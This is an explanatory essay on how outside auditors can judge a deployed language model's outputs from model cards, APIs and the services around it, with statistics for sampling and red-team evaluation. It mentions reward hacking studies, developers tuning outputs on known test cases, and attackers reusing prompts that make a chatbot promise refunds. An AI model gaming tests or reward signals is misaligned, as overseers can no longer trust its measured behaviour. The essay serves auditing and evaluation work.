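# Model cards, APIs and microservices as evidence about what an AI model outputs

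## What stands between a model and the outputs an auditor sees?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The companies that train the most capable models mostly keep them on their own machines, so anyone else who wants to check how a model behaves has to do it from outside. This is part of AI auditing, which *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes as independent evaluation of how well and how safely AI systems perform once they are in use.

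A bank, for example, might put a chatbot on its website and rent the model behind it from an AI company. Three intermediaries then separate that model from an auditor. The first is the model card, a document in which the AI company describes the model, its intended uses and its test results. The second is the application programming interface (API), through which the bank's software sends prompts to the model and receives replies. The third is a handful of microservices, small separately run programs that each do one job. They prepare the customer's question before it reaches the model and check the reply before the customer reads it.

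### A reply is one draw from a distribution

Language models work in tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or other small pieces of text. The network reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in, until it picks a token that marks the end. A model is therefore a function that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over whole replies, which is how *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines it. The usual notation is P(y|x), the probability of reply y given input x. For a reply of n tokens it is a product:

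P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Two calls with the same prompt can return different replies, and neither is the model's definitive answer. An auditor sees only samples from the distribution P. If a model quotes the wrong overdraft fee in one reply out of twenty, the error will not appear in a single test 95% of the time, and it will not appear in any of ten independent tests about 60% of the time.

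The number of possible replies is also enormous. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, a model from Meta with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, whose users often ask for replies of 250 tokens. The number of distinct replies of that length has more than 1,200 digits. In practice the problem is more manageable, because in ordinary language only a few tokens have much probability at each position. The distribution also depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Changing the temperature changes P(y|x) without changing the model.

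Here, an auditor is anyone who examines an AI system to report on it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) describe three types: internal auditors, who work for the company; external auditors, whom the company hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. Other authors call every outsider a third party.

An auditor tests an audit claim, which is a statement about behaviour precise enough for observations to count against it, such as "the chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee in at least 99 replies out of 100". Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true. Financial auditors have settled terms for judging evidence. *AS 1105*, the evidence rule of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, distinguishes the relevance of evidence from its reliability. A high score on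 a mathematics test may be reliable but irrelevant to whether the chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee.

### Checkpoint, endpoint and deployed system

People use "the model" to mean three different things. A checkpoint is the set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one moment. An endpoint is an address where an API offers one named model. The deployed system, which users interact with, consists of the model and all the services around it.

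Product names in chatbot apps do not always correspond neatly to model names in APIs. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) had to match products in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps to names in the corresponding APIs. It matched "GPT 5.4 Thinking" to gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, which includes a date, and "GPT 5.3 Instant" to gpt-5.3-chat-latest, which does not. Two Gemini products, one fast and one slower, shared a single API name and differed in a reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues call their matching approximate because providers do not generally reveal which checkpoint produced a given reply in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) calls even a model identified by name "a moving target", since providers make many updates without announcing them.

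An auditor who knew the checkpoint would also need to know about the system around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists parts of a system that can change its behaviour while the checkpoint stays the same, including the standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the sources the system consults, its memory, and the rules that route requests among several models. If a company loosened one filter, or changed the routing for some users at certain hours, an audit from the week before would no longer describe the product.

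Let P(y|x) be the checkpoint's output distribution. Gao and colleagues write Q(y|x) for the distribution of an API's outputs, and S(y|x) can stand for the deployed system's.

In the bank's case a customer types x, say "Will you refund my overdraft fee?" The bank's software looks up its fee rules, adds them and a set of standing instructions (the system prompt) to the question, and sends the enlarged text h(x) to the endpoint. The endpoint returns a draft y′. A filter then checks the draft for promises the bank does not want to make, and either lets it through or puts a polite referral to a branch in its place. Call the result g(y′). If h and g are fixed rules, then

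S(y|x) = the sum of Q(y′|h(x)) over all drafts y′ for which g(y′) = y

The auditor loses information in the sum. When a customer reads the referral, the draft behind it may have contained a promise of a refund, an invented fee or an insult. The filter turns all of these into the same sentence, so nobody can recover Q from S alone.

### Who controls what

The AI company trains the checkpoint and writes the card. Whoever hosts the endpoint decides which weights run there and in what form. The host may be the AI company or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models built by others. The host can also run filters and routing behind the endpoint, where the bank cannot see them. The bank controls the system prompt, the fee documents and its own filter, unless it bought these from a contractor. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that responsibility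 for putting a model into service may fall to a systems integrator, a customer organisation or a platform provider.

So the bank answers to its customers for a model whose weights it has never seen, and the AI company doesn't control what the bank's filter removes. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) surveys existing audits and finds that they focus on the capabilities of general-purpose models and on finished applications, and that auditors have limited access to some of the platform components in between.

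### Levels of access

How far an auditor can see past the intermediaries depends on what access the companies give. The table follows the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with the bank's case added. In the table, chain-of-thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text.

| Level | What the auditor can reach | In the bank's case |
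|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the resulting outputs | Questions typed into the website, or prompts sent to the API |
| Grey-box | Also part of the workings: chain-of-thought, sampling probabilities, some activations | The probability the model gave to "yes" before the software drew a token |
| White-box | Also the full activations, the weights and the architecture | The AI company's checkpoint itself |
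| Outside-the-box | Training data and details, source code, documentation, logs, custom fine-tuning, model versions with minimal safety training, organisational records | The card, the code of the bank's filter, its stored conversations |

The first three levels are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor can have a lot of it without being able to query the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They count a model card as one of its more limited forms, much less detailed than full documentation of training and testing. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff, since what employees do can differ from written procedures.

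Papers define these labels differently. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data, is white-box access for Casper and colleagues, grey-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), and outside-the-box access for Brundage and colleagues. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs, prompts and document stores, but not the weights. Typically, a business that deploys somebody else's model has this access, as the bank does. By the table above, the same bank has black-box access to the model and outside-the-box access to its own services. Readers therefore can't tell what an auditor had access to from the term "grey-box access" alone.

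Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get only black-box access, through an API. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Cen and Alur treat it as the minimum for a meaningful audit and give good reasons for starting there: it exposes no trade secrets, the same test still works after the company retrains the model, and the auditor can attribute the evidence to the system with certainty. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access hides which parts a system has, so an auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. The input space is also too large for sampling to cover efficiently, so the results depend on how skilfully the evaluator chose the prompts.

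The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always sufficient. But their point about attribution needs qualifying, because an auditor can attribute the evidence with certainty only to whatever they queried. Answers from the bank's website are evidence about S, and are evidence about P only under further assumptions.

### Disclosure and examination

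In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) sort evidence by how the auditor obtained it, drawing on the earlier *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* by Hauer, Krafft and Zweig. Evidence by disclosure is what the provider tells the auditor, for instance in a model card, and the auditor has to rely on its being correct. Evidence by examination comes from experiments the auditor runs with access granted by the provider. The auditor can also use these experiments to check what the provider disclosed earlier.

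Auditors cannot always examine a system, even when everyone cooperates. Benbouzid and colleagues tested their procedure on a nearly finished system that recommends settings for a safety component, and found that some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible.

Accountants would rank examination above disclosure. Under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, the older number for its evidence rule, evidence an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than the company's own. AI audits don't fit this ranking neatly. Querying an API seems direct because the auditor designs the test and records the result, but the provider's own servers produce every reply. Logs that the bank hands over are disclosure, even though they look like measurements, and the auditor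 depends on the bank for their completeness.

### The chain of assumptions

An auditor who has read the card and run tests through the API needs four assumptions to conclude anything about the replies the bank's customers read.

1. The card is accurate: the developer's description fits P. A card describes a release, as *LAAF* (2026) points out, and the system in use may have moved away from it since through fine-tuning, new prompts or changes in what it looks up.

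2. The API serves the documented model: Q = P. Gao and colleagues give an ordinary commercial reason for doubt, which is that a host can cut costs by storing the weights at lower precision and may not notify its customers. Fraud is possible as well. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found one whose "GPT-5" gave replies statistically distinguishable from those of the official model.

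3. The product behaves like the API: S = Q, at least where the claim is concerned. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts both ways and found that the scores often diverged, with the API ahead on average. The bank built its services in order to make S differ from Q, so the auditor can assume only that the difference does not touch the claim.

4. The provider treats the auditor like anyone else: S is the same for the auditor's account as for a customer's. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place.

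Not every claim needs all four. An auditor who opens an account at the bank and puts customers' questions to the chatbot measures S directly, without the card or the API, and needs only the assumption of equal treatment. But the auditor learns little about causes this way. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), on AI systems that recommend housing, gives the example of a product that leaves out a cheap apartment. Nobody can tell from outside whether the ranking step disfavoured it or the search step never returned it. This may not matter to a regulator who only wants customers to read the correct fee, but one who has to decide whether the bank or the AI company should repair the fault will need to know where P, Q and S diverge.

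## What does a model card tell an auditor, and can it be checked?

An auditor who relies on a model card is trusting the company under audit. The auditor can avoid this by repeating the tests behind the card's numbers, but only if the developer documented them in enough detail. Most published cards leave out something an auditor would need.

### The original proposal

Model cards began as a proposal by nine researchers, most of them at Google. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, pointed out that makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how each part performs under different test conditions, and that developers of machine-learning models had no standard format for doing the same. They proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections:

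1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type of model and licence.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics: the performance measures, any decision thresholds, and how the developer estimated uncertainty.
5. Evaluation data: the test sets, and why the developer chose them.
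6. Training data: the same information, where the developer can give it.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, for each factor and for combinations of factors.
8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Two of the requests Mitchell and colleagues make matter particularly to auditors. Developers should include some test sets that third parties can use to run the same test. They should also report results separately for each group of people the model may affect, and for combinations of groups, because averages can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed lawsuit of 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges observed that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men,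 so neither total showed that Black women were shut out of both jobs.

One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. The card gives four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. The program missed a larger share of men's smiles than of women's. It also had a much higher false discovery rate for older men, meaning it was wrong more often when it labelled them as smiling. The developers say they could not compare error rates by race or skin type because CelebA has no labels for them.

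The other example is a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The testers put words for different identities into template sentences and measured, for each word, how well the scores separated toxic sentences from harmless ones. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", as some of its users had already noticed. Version 5 performed far more evenly across the words. An auditor who relied on version 1's results would have been badly wrong about version 5, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

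### FactSheets and system cards

A card of this kind describes a checkpoint, not the deployed system that the bank's customers use. FactSheets, which researchers at IBM also proposed in 2018, document a whole AI service, which may contain several models. The researchers based the format on the declarations of conformity that suppliers issue in other industries. A FactSheet for the bank's chatbot would cover the fee look-up and the filter as well as the model.

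System cards, which AI companies now publish for their main models, fall between the two. They cover the model together with the developer's own safeguards and safety tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared what five companies had published about their leading models of late 2025 and found large differences in scope and depth. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety section, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) by several outside organisations. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 described the system in the most detail, with studies of the model's internal workings and of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, and Meta's document for Llama 4 covered the environmental footprint. A buyer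 comparing all five on one risk may find that one document reports a set of experiments and another has only a sentence.

The wider scope makes a system card more relevant to what users see, but also harder to check. An outsider can rerun a public benchmark on a model with open weights, but the developer's safeguards usually run only on the developer's servers. No system card from the AI company covers the filter the bank added afterwards.

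### How complete are the cards?

The largest count of model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on the site in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search of the cards found that 74.3% had a filled-in section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 47% had a filled-in evaluation section.

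A filled-in section may still contain little information. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic and found results in only 26.9% of those sections, or about four in every hundred cards overall. The results tended to be averages over a whole test set, without the breakdown by group requested in the original proposal.

Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face cards three years later. More than 90% covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% addressed bias. The improvement on 2022 is partly due to sampling, since Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those of abandoned hobby projects. The format was still not standardized. The 100 cards and the five companies' documents used 947 different section titles, and information about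 how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

Mamirov and colleagues then automated the scoring for 50 models. A program searched the web for documentation, and three language models voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Safety topics carried the most weight. The 50 models together lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

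*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies rather than individual model cards. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a company discloses about its flagship model, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the indicators also changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new, and the team made several of them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

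The sample changed as well. According to Stanford CRFM's web page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), xAI and Midjourney (14 points each), Alibaba (26) and DeepSeek (32) entered the Index for the first time. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the team had to compile the other reports from public material. Some of the decline still reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

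The two scoring systems can produce opposite results for the same company. xAI was among the best in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, at about 80%, but joint last in the Index. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, and its program could draw on any web page. A third of the Index covers the data, computing power and labour that went into a model, and xAI disclosed almost nothing about these. The Atlas's topics are more relevant to an auditor interested in outputs, but its method is weaker because its language model can label a passage "detailed" without checking whether it is true. In the Index, two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, though they did not test the companies' statements either.

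Completeness also depends on which documents an auditor reads. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 26 models that write computer code and scored what their developers disclosed on 20 topics, such as licences, energy use, accuracy and workers' pay. On its scale of 0 to 5, a document gets one point for mentioning a topic and the fifth only if it offers something verifiable, such as a link or a specific figure. The model cards alone averaged 1.77. The average rose to 2.82 when the researchers followed each card's references to technical papers, dataset descriptions and code repositories.

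Following the references also changed the apparent trend. Xu and colleagues looked for large changes in disclosure between one release of a model and the next. They counted 14 deteriorations and 7 improvements using the cards alone, but 7 deteriorations and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents. None of the cards for the four OLMo models mentions carbon emissions. The technical papers give figures for the first two generations but not the third, a decline in disclosure that can't be seen from the cards. An auditor who finds a gap in a card should therefore look further before reporting that the developer has disclosed nothing. Wan and colleagues' own searches also missed relevant material. An AI agent found material that the team had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found material that the agent had missed for 8.

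### Checking one sentence

Suppose the card for the bank's model contains the claim "scores 92% on benchmark B", where B is a set of 500 questions about consumer banking. To repeat the test and interpret the result, an auditor needs to know the following.

| What the auditor needs to know | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Which questions | Benchmarks have versions and subsets of unequal difficulty |
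| Which checkpoint | Another size or release of the same model may score differently |
| The prompts | Wording, worked examples and access to tools all affect the answers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature changes the distribution of replies, and a cap on length can cut off a reply before the answer |
| Safeguards on or off | A filter that blocks a harmless reply turns a right answer into a failure. On a test of harmful requests, the same filter raises the score |
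| The grader | A program that looks for "35" may reject "thirty-five", and a language model used as a grader makes mistakes of its own |
| Number of runs, and how the developer combined them | The figure may be one run, an average, or the best of several |
| Overlap with the training data | The model may have memorised the answers |

A benchmark's name alone is often ambiguous. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examine a claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. They traced the number to its source and found that it was the model's accuracy on MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family.

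The method of combining runs can matter more than anything else in the table. If a model answers each question correctly 40% of the time, and the developer counts a question as solved when any of five attempts is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A bank that read this as "right 92% of the time" would overestimate the model's accuracy for its customers, who each get only one attempt, with a 40% chance of a correct answer.

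The auditor also has to decide how large a discrepancy counts against the card. If the model had the same 92% chance of success on each of the 500 questions, the score of a single run would have a standard deviation of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.2 percentage points, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. An auditor who got 89% would then have no good reason to accuse the developer. But if the model answered the same 460 questions correctly every time and failed the same 40, repeated runs would give identical scores, and even a one-point gap would mean that the two tests differed somehow. The auditor can find out which case applies only from the spread across several runs. Mitchell and colleagues asked for this information in 2018, under "metrics".

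Reuel and colleagues measured how often such details are available, using about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For every combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked for a minimum set of settings. These were the temperature and the maximum reply length, plus a few more for tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of combinations. Temperature was missing in 93.9% and maximum length in 95.6%. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outside party had published results, outside parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers reported 0.0%.

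That last figure probably overstates the problem. The data came from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so a setting that a developer reported only in an appendix to a long system card may count as missing. *ES-Trace* shows how much can be found in linked documents. On the other hand, the minimum was undemanding, since it did not include the grader, the safeguards or the number of runs.

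Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the companies' own disclosures. The companies tended to publish evaluations of their flagship models, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to reproduce them. A company earns the Index's points for reproducibility only if it has released both the code and the prompts. No company disclosed enough to earn the point for the last row of the table, the overlap between test questions and training data. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

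The smile detector's card compares well with this. It gives the version, the test set, the decision threshold and the method behind the confidence intervals, so anyone who had the program could have repeated the test. A smile detector is easier to document because it takes a photograph and returns one number, without a prompt or random sampling. The nine sections have a place for the version, the data and the uncertainty, but not for prompts, temperature or active safeguards, which hardly mattered for most models in 2018.

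### What the developer chooses to report

Even if a card filled in every row of the table, the developer would still choose what to measure. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the honesty of whoever writes it. They thought cards were unlikely to be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or accidental, and recommended third-party audits as well.

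Independent results are the obvious remedy, but they are scarce. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. They found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these gaps will be noise, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling variation. The rest presumably come from differences in set-up like those in the table, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings.

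An accurate average can also mislead the bank. If benchmark B covers ten topics of equal size, a model could score 92% overall by scoring 100% on nine topics and 20% on the tenth. If the tenth topic is overdraft fees, the model is useless for the bank's main purpose. A breakdown by topic would reveal this, just as the breakdown by age revealed the smile detector's trouble with older men. Even with a breakdown, the bank can't know which customer will get a wrong answer.

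A reported score may also belong to a different version of the model from the one released. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta near the top of the leaderboard, and it belonged to an unreleased version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The announcement called this an "experimental chat version", but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena put it through the same voting. LMArena changed its rules for submissions and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

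Outsiders could settle the question because Meta had published the weights, which let LMArena run the released model itself. With a closed model, they would have had only the API and could not have known whether it served the version behind the published score.

Mismatches also arise when no leaderboard ranking is at stake. Xu and colleagues found several by hand. The card for StarCoder2-15B refers to a paper that reports carbon emissions for the two smaller StarCoder2 models, with the figure for the largest to follow. The cards for two older Qwen models link to code repositories that now describe Qwen3, because the developer renamed the repositories. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's page links to a paper about an earlier method. For Code Llama 34B, the card gives 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training nine models, while the paper, which the developer updated after a later release, gives 228.55 tonnes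 for twelve. These mismatches barely changed the averages in *ES-Trace*, but any of them could lead an auditor with a question about one model to a wrong answer, even if the auditor cites the source correctly.

### What outsiders make of cards

In 2023, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 lawyers, researchers and advocates who work on AI policy, most of them in the United States, for *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024). Each participant chose a type of document, such as Google's model cards or Meta's system cards, and commented aloud while reading a real example. Participants found these documents valuable overall, but criticized them for more than missing fields.

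Several participants suspected that companies publish cards for the models that make them look good and not for the riskier ones. One participant saw that Meta's system card for the Instagram feed listed only some of the rules for choosing posts, and wondered whether the company had picked the harmless ones. Others objected that the numbers were irrelevant. A researcher who worried about surveillance said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." In the auditors' terms from the previous section, this objection is about relevance, and more detail about temperature or prompts would not answer it. Participants also thought that companies use lists of limitations to shift responsibility onto users, and that transparency rarely changes anything unless somebody can act on it.

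The study was done at Microsoft Research, and some of those invited refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. The researchers therefore suspect that their sample leans towards people sympathetic to the industry's efforts. The interviews also predate the long system cards of the past two years. They are good evidence of what informed readers worry about, but they cannot establish whether companies really choose which models to document in this way.

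Participants in the interviews explained that companies' lawyers resist documenting possible harms, because a company that has acknowledged a harm in writing may be liable for it. If they are right, this could be an argument for model cards, since developers have a reason to be careful about what they put in writing. When an AI company publishes "scores 92% on benchmark B", a customer, a competitor or a journalist can test the claim, and the company will find it harder to disown than a salesman's assurance over the phone. Some laws now require such documentation, which gives developers more to lose from a false statement.

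Developers may also have a commercial reason to write cards. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Over the following three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people read the cards when choosing a model.

A card is also the natural place to start, as the rise from 1.77 to 2.82 in *ES-Trace* shows. Most of that gain came from references that a program can follow because the developers had entered them in structured fields. An auditor of the bank's model can work the same way, using the table as a list of questions. If the card and its linked documents leave any unanswered, the auditor can write to the AI company, which should have the prompts, the settings and the number of runs on file if it ran the test properly.

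## What can an auditor infer by querying an API?

An auditor who cannot get the missing settings from the AI company can still test the model through its API. These tests are a good way to measure how often the model fails on a given kind of prompt, but they will probably miss failures too rare to turn up in an affordable number of queries. The auditor can also seldom tell from the replies alone why the model fails.

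### What the API returns

A request to an API specifies a model and a prompt, usually with settings such as the temperature and a maximum length. The response contains the text of the reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of its tokens, often with those of a few likely alternatives. The weights and activations stay on the provider's machines, and many providers also withhold the full chain-of-thought.

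Token probabilities can save an auditor many queries. Suppose the bank's model has to answer yes or no to a question about fees, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. An auditor whose API returns probabilities can read that number from one response. An auditor who gets only text has to estimate it by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers, which takes about 2,100 calls to bring the standard error down to one percentage point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the probabilities whenever the answer is the first thing the model writes. The method fails if the model reasons before answering, because the probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning, which differs from call to call.

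### Sampling error

If an auditor sends n independent prompts and a share p of the replies fail, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Suppose an auditor is testing the claim that the bank's chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee in at least 99% of replies. If 985 of 1,000 replies are right, the interval for the share of right answers is 97.7% to 99.3%, so the claim may still be true. If 9,850 of 10,000 are right, the interval is 98.3% to 98.7%, and the claim is almost certainly false. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries.

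The error has two components, which Miller separates. Some questions are harder than others, so the score depends on which ones the auditor happened to pick. The model also answers the same question differently on different calls. If x is the model's chance of success on a question and σ² is the variance of its score on that question from call to call, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + the average of σ²) / n

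Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of different questions would halve it. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the variance, because a question the model would get right 60% of the time can then become one it always gets right.

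The first term matters only for some claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A model that always answers the same 460 of 500 banking questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 92%, but an auditor estimating its accuracy on other banking questions still has to allow for chance in which 500 were selected.

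The standard error formula also requires independent prompts, but the prompts in a test set are often related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller corrected for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, identifies a related problem in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports that four of 328 prompts produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of replies that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to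 users because they receive individual replies.

### When no failure appears

The formula breaks down when the auditor finds no failures, because p = 0 gives a standard error of zero. The auditor can ask instead how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent queries all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

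n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for their operations.

An auditor who sends 3,000 queries without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure rate into a number of failures by multiplying it by the expected number of queries. For a service that gives 10 million replies a day, the upper limit is then 10,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need to send 30 million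 queries without a failure, which equals three days of the service's traffic.

Public test sets are much smaller than that. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate if a model passes every one. Kaur also asks how well such a result distinguishes a risky model from a safer one. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance. A perfect score is thus only weak evidence that a developer has halved the failure rate. The test is quite informative about more common failures, since a model that fails once in 100 prompts would almost never pass every prompt.

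The limit is higher still if the prompts are related. Suppose the 3,000 queries come in families of 25 paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent queries and raises the limit to roughly 0.34%, or 34,000 failures a day. Kaur treats this calculation as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the families for the final figure.

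### Inputs the audit did not cover

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the audit's inputs. Suppose all 3,000 of the auditor's questions are in English, while one customer in fifty writes in Spanish and gets a wrong answer one time in ten. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit, and the auditor could send another million English questions without discovering it. A test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless the auditor assumes some connection between the test inputs and the real ones.

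Kaur compared two sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against the real queries. The designers wanted prompts that resemble attacks, so this gap is expected, but it means an auditor can infer little about ordinary use from a clean result on these sets. Nobody knows how well the sets represent real attacks, because there is no large public collection of such attacks.

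Attackers also choose their inputs. Someone who finds a prompt that makes the bank's chatbot promise a refund can use it all day and share it with others, which raises the failure rate even though the model has not changed.

Auditors can also search for failures by adapting each prompt to the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run one trial, since each prompt depends on the ones before. A single trial can still provide strong evidence. If the expert's method would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding none divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. An auditor using fixed prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 replies without a failure for equally strong evidence. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get because the auditor has to try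 the method on models known to have the fault and on models known not to, and developers rarely publish such figures.

An auditor can also extrapolate beyond the sampled prompts. A prompt the model usually refuses may still have a small chance p of producing a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure p for every test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful reply.

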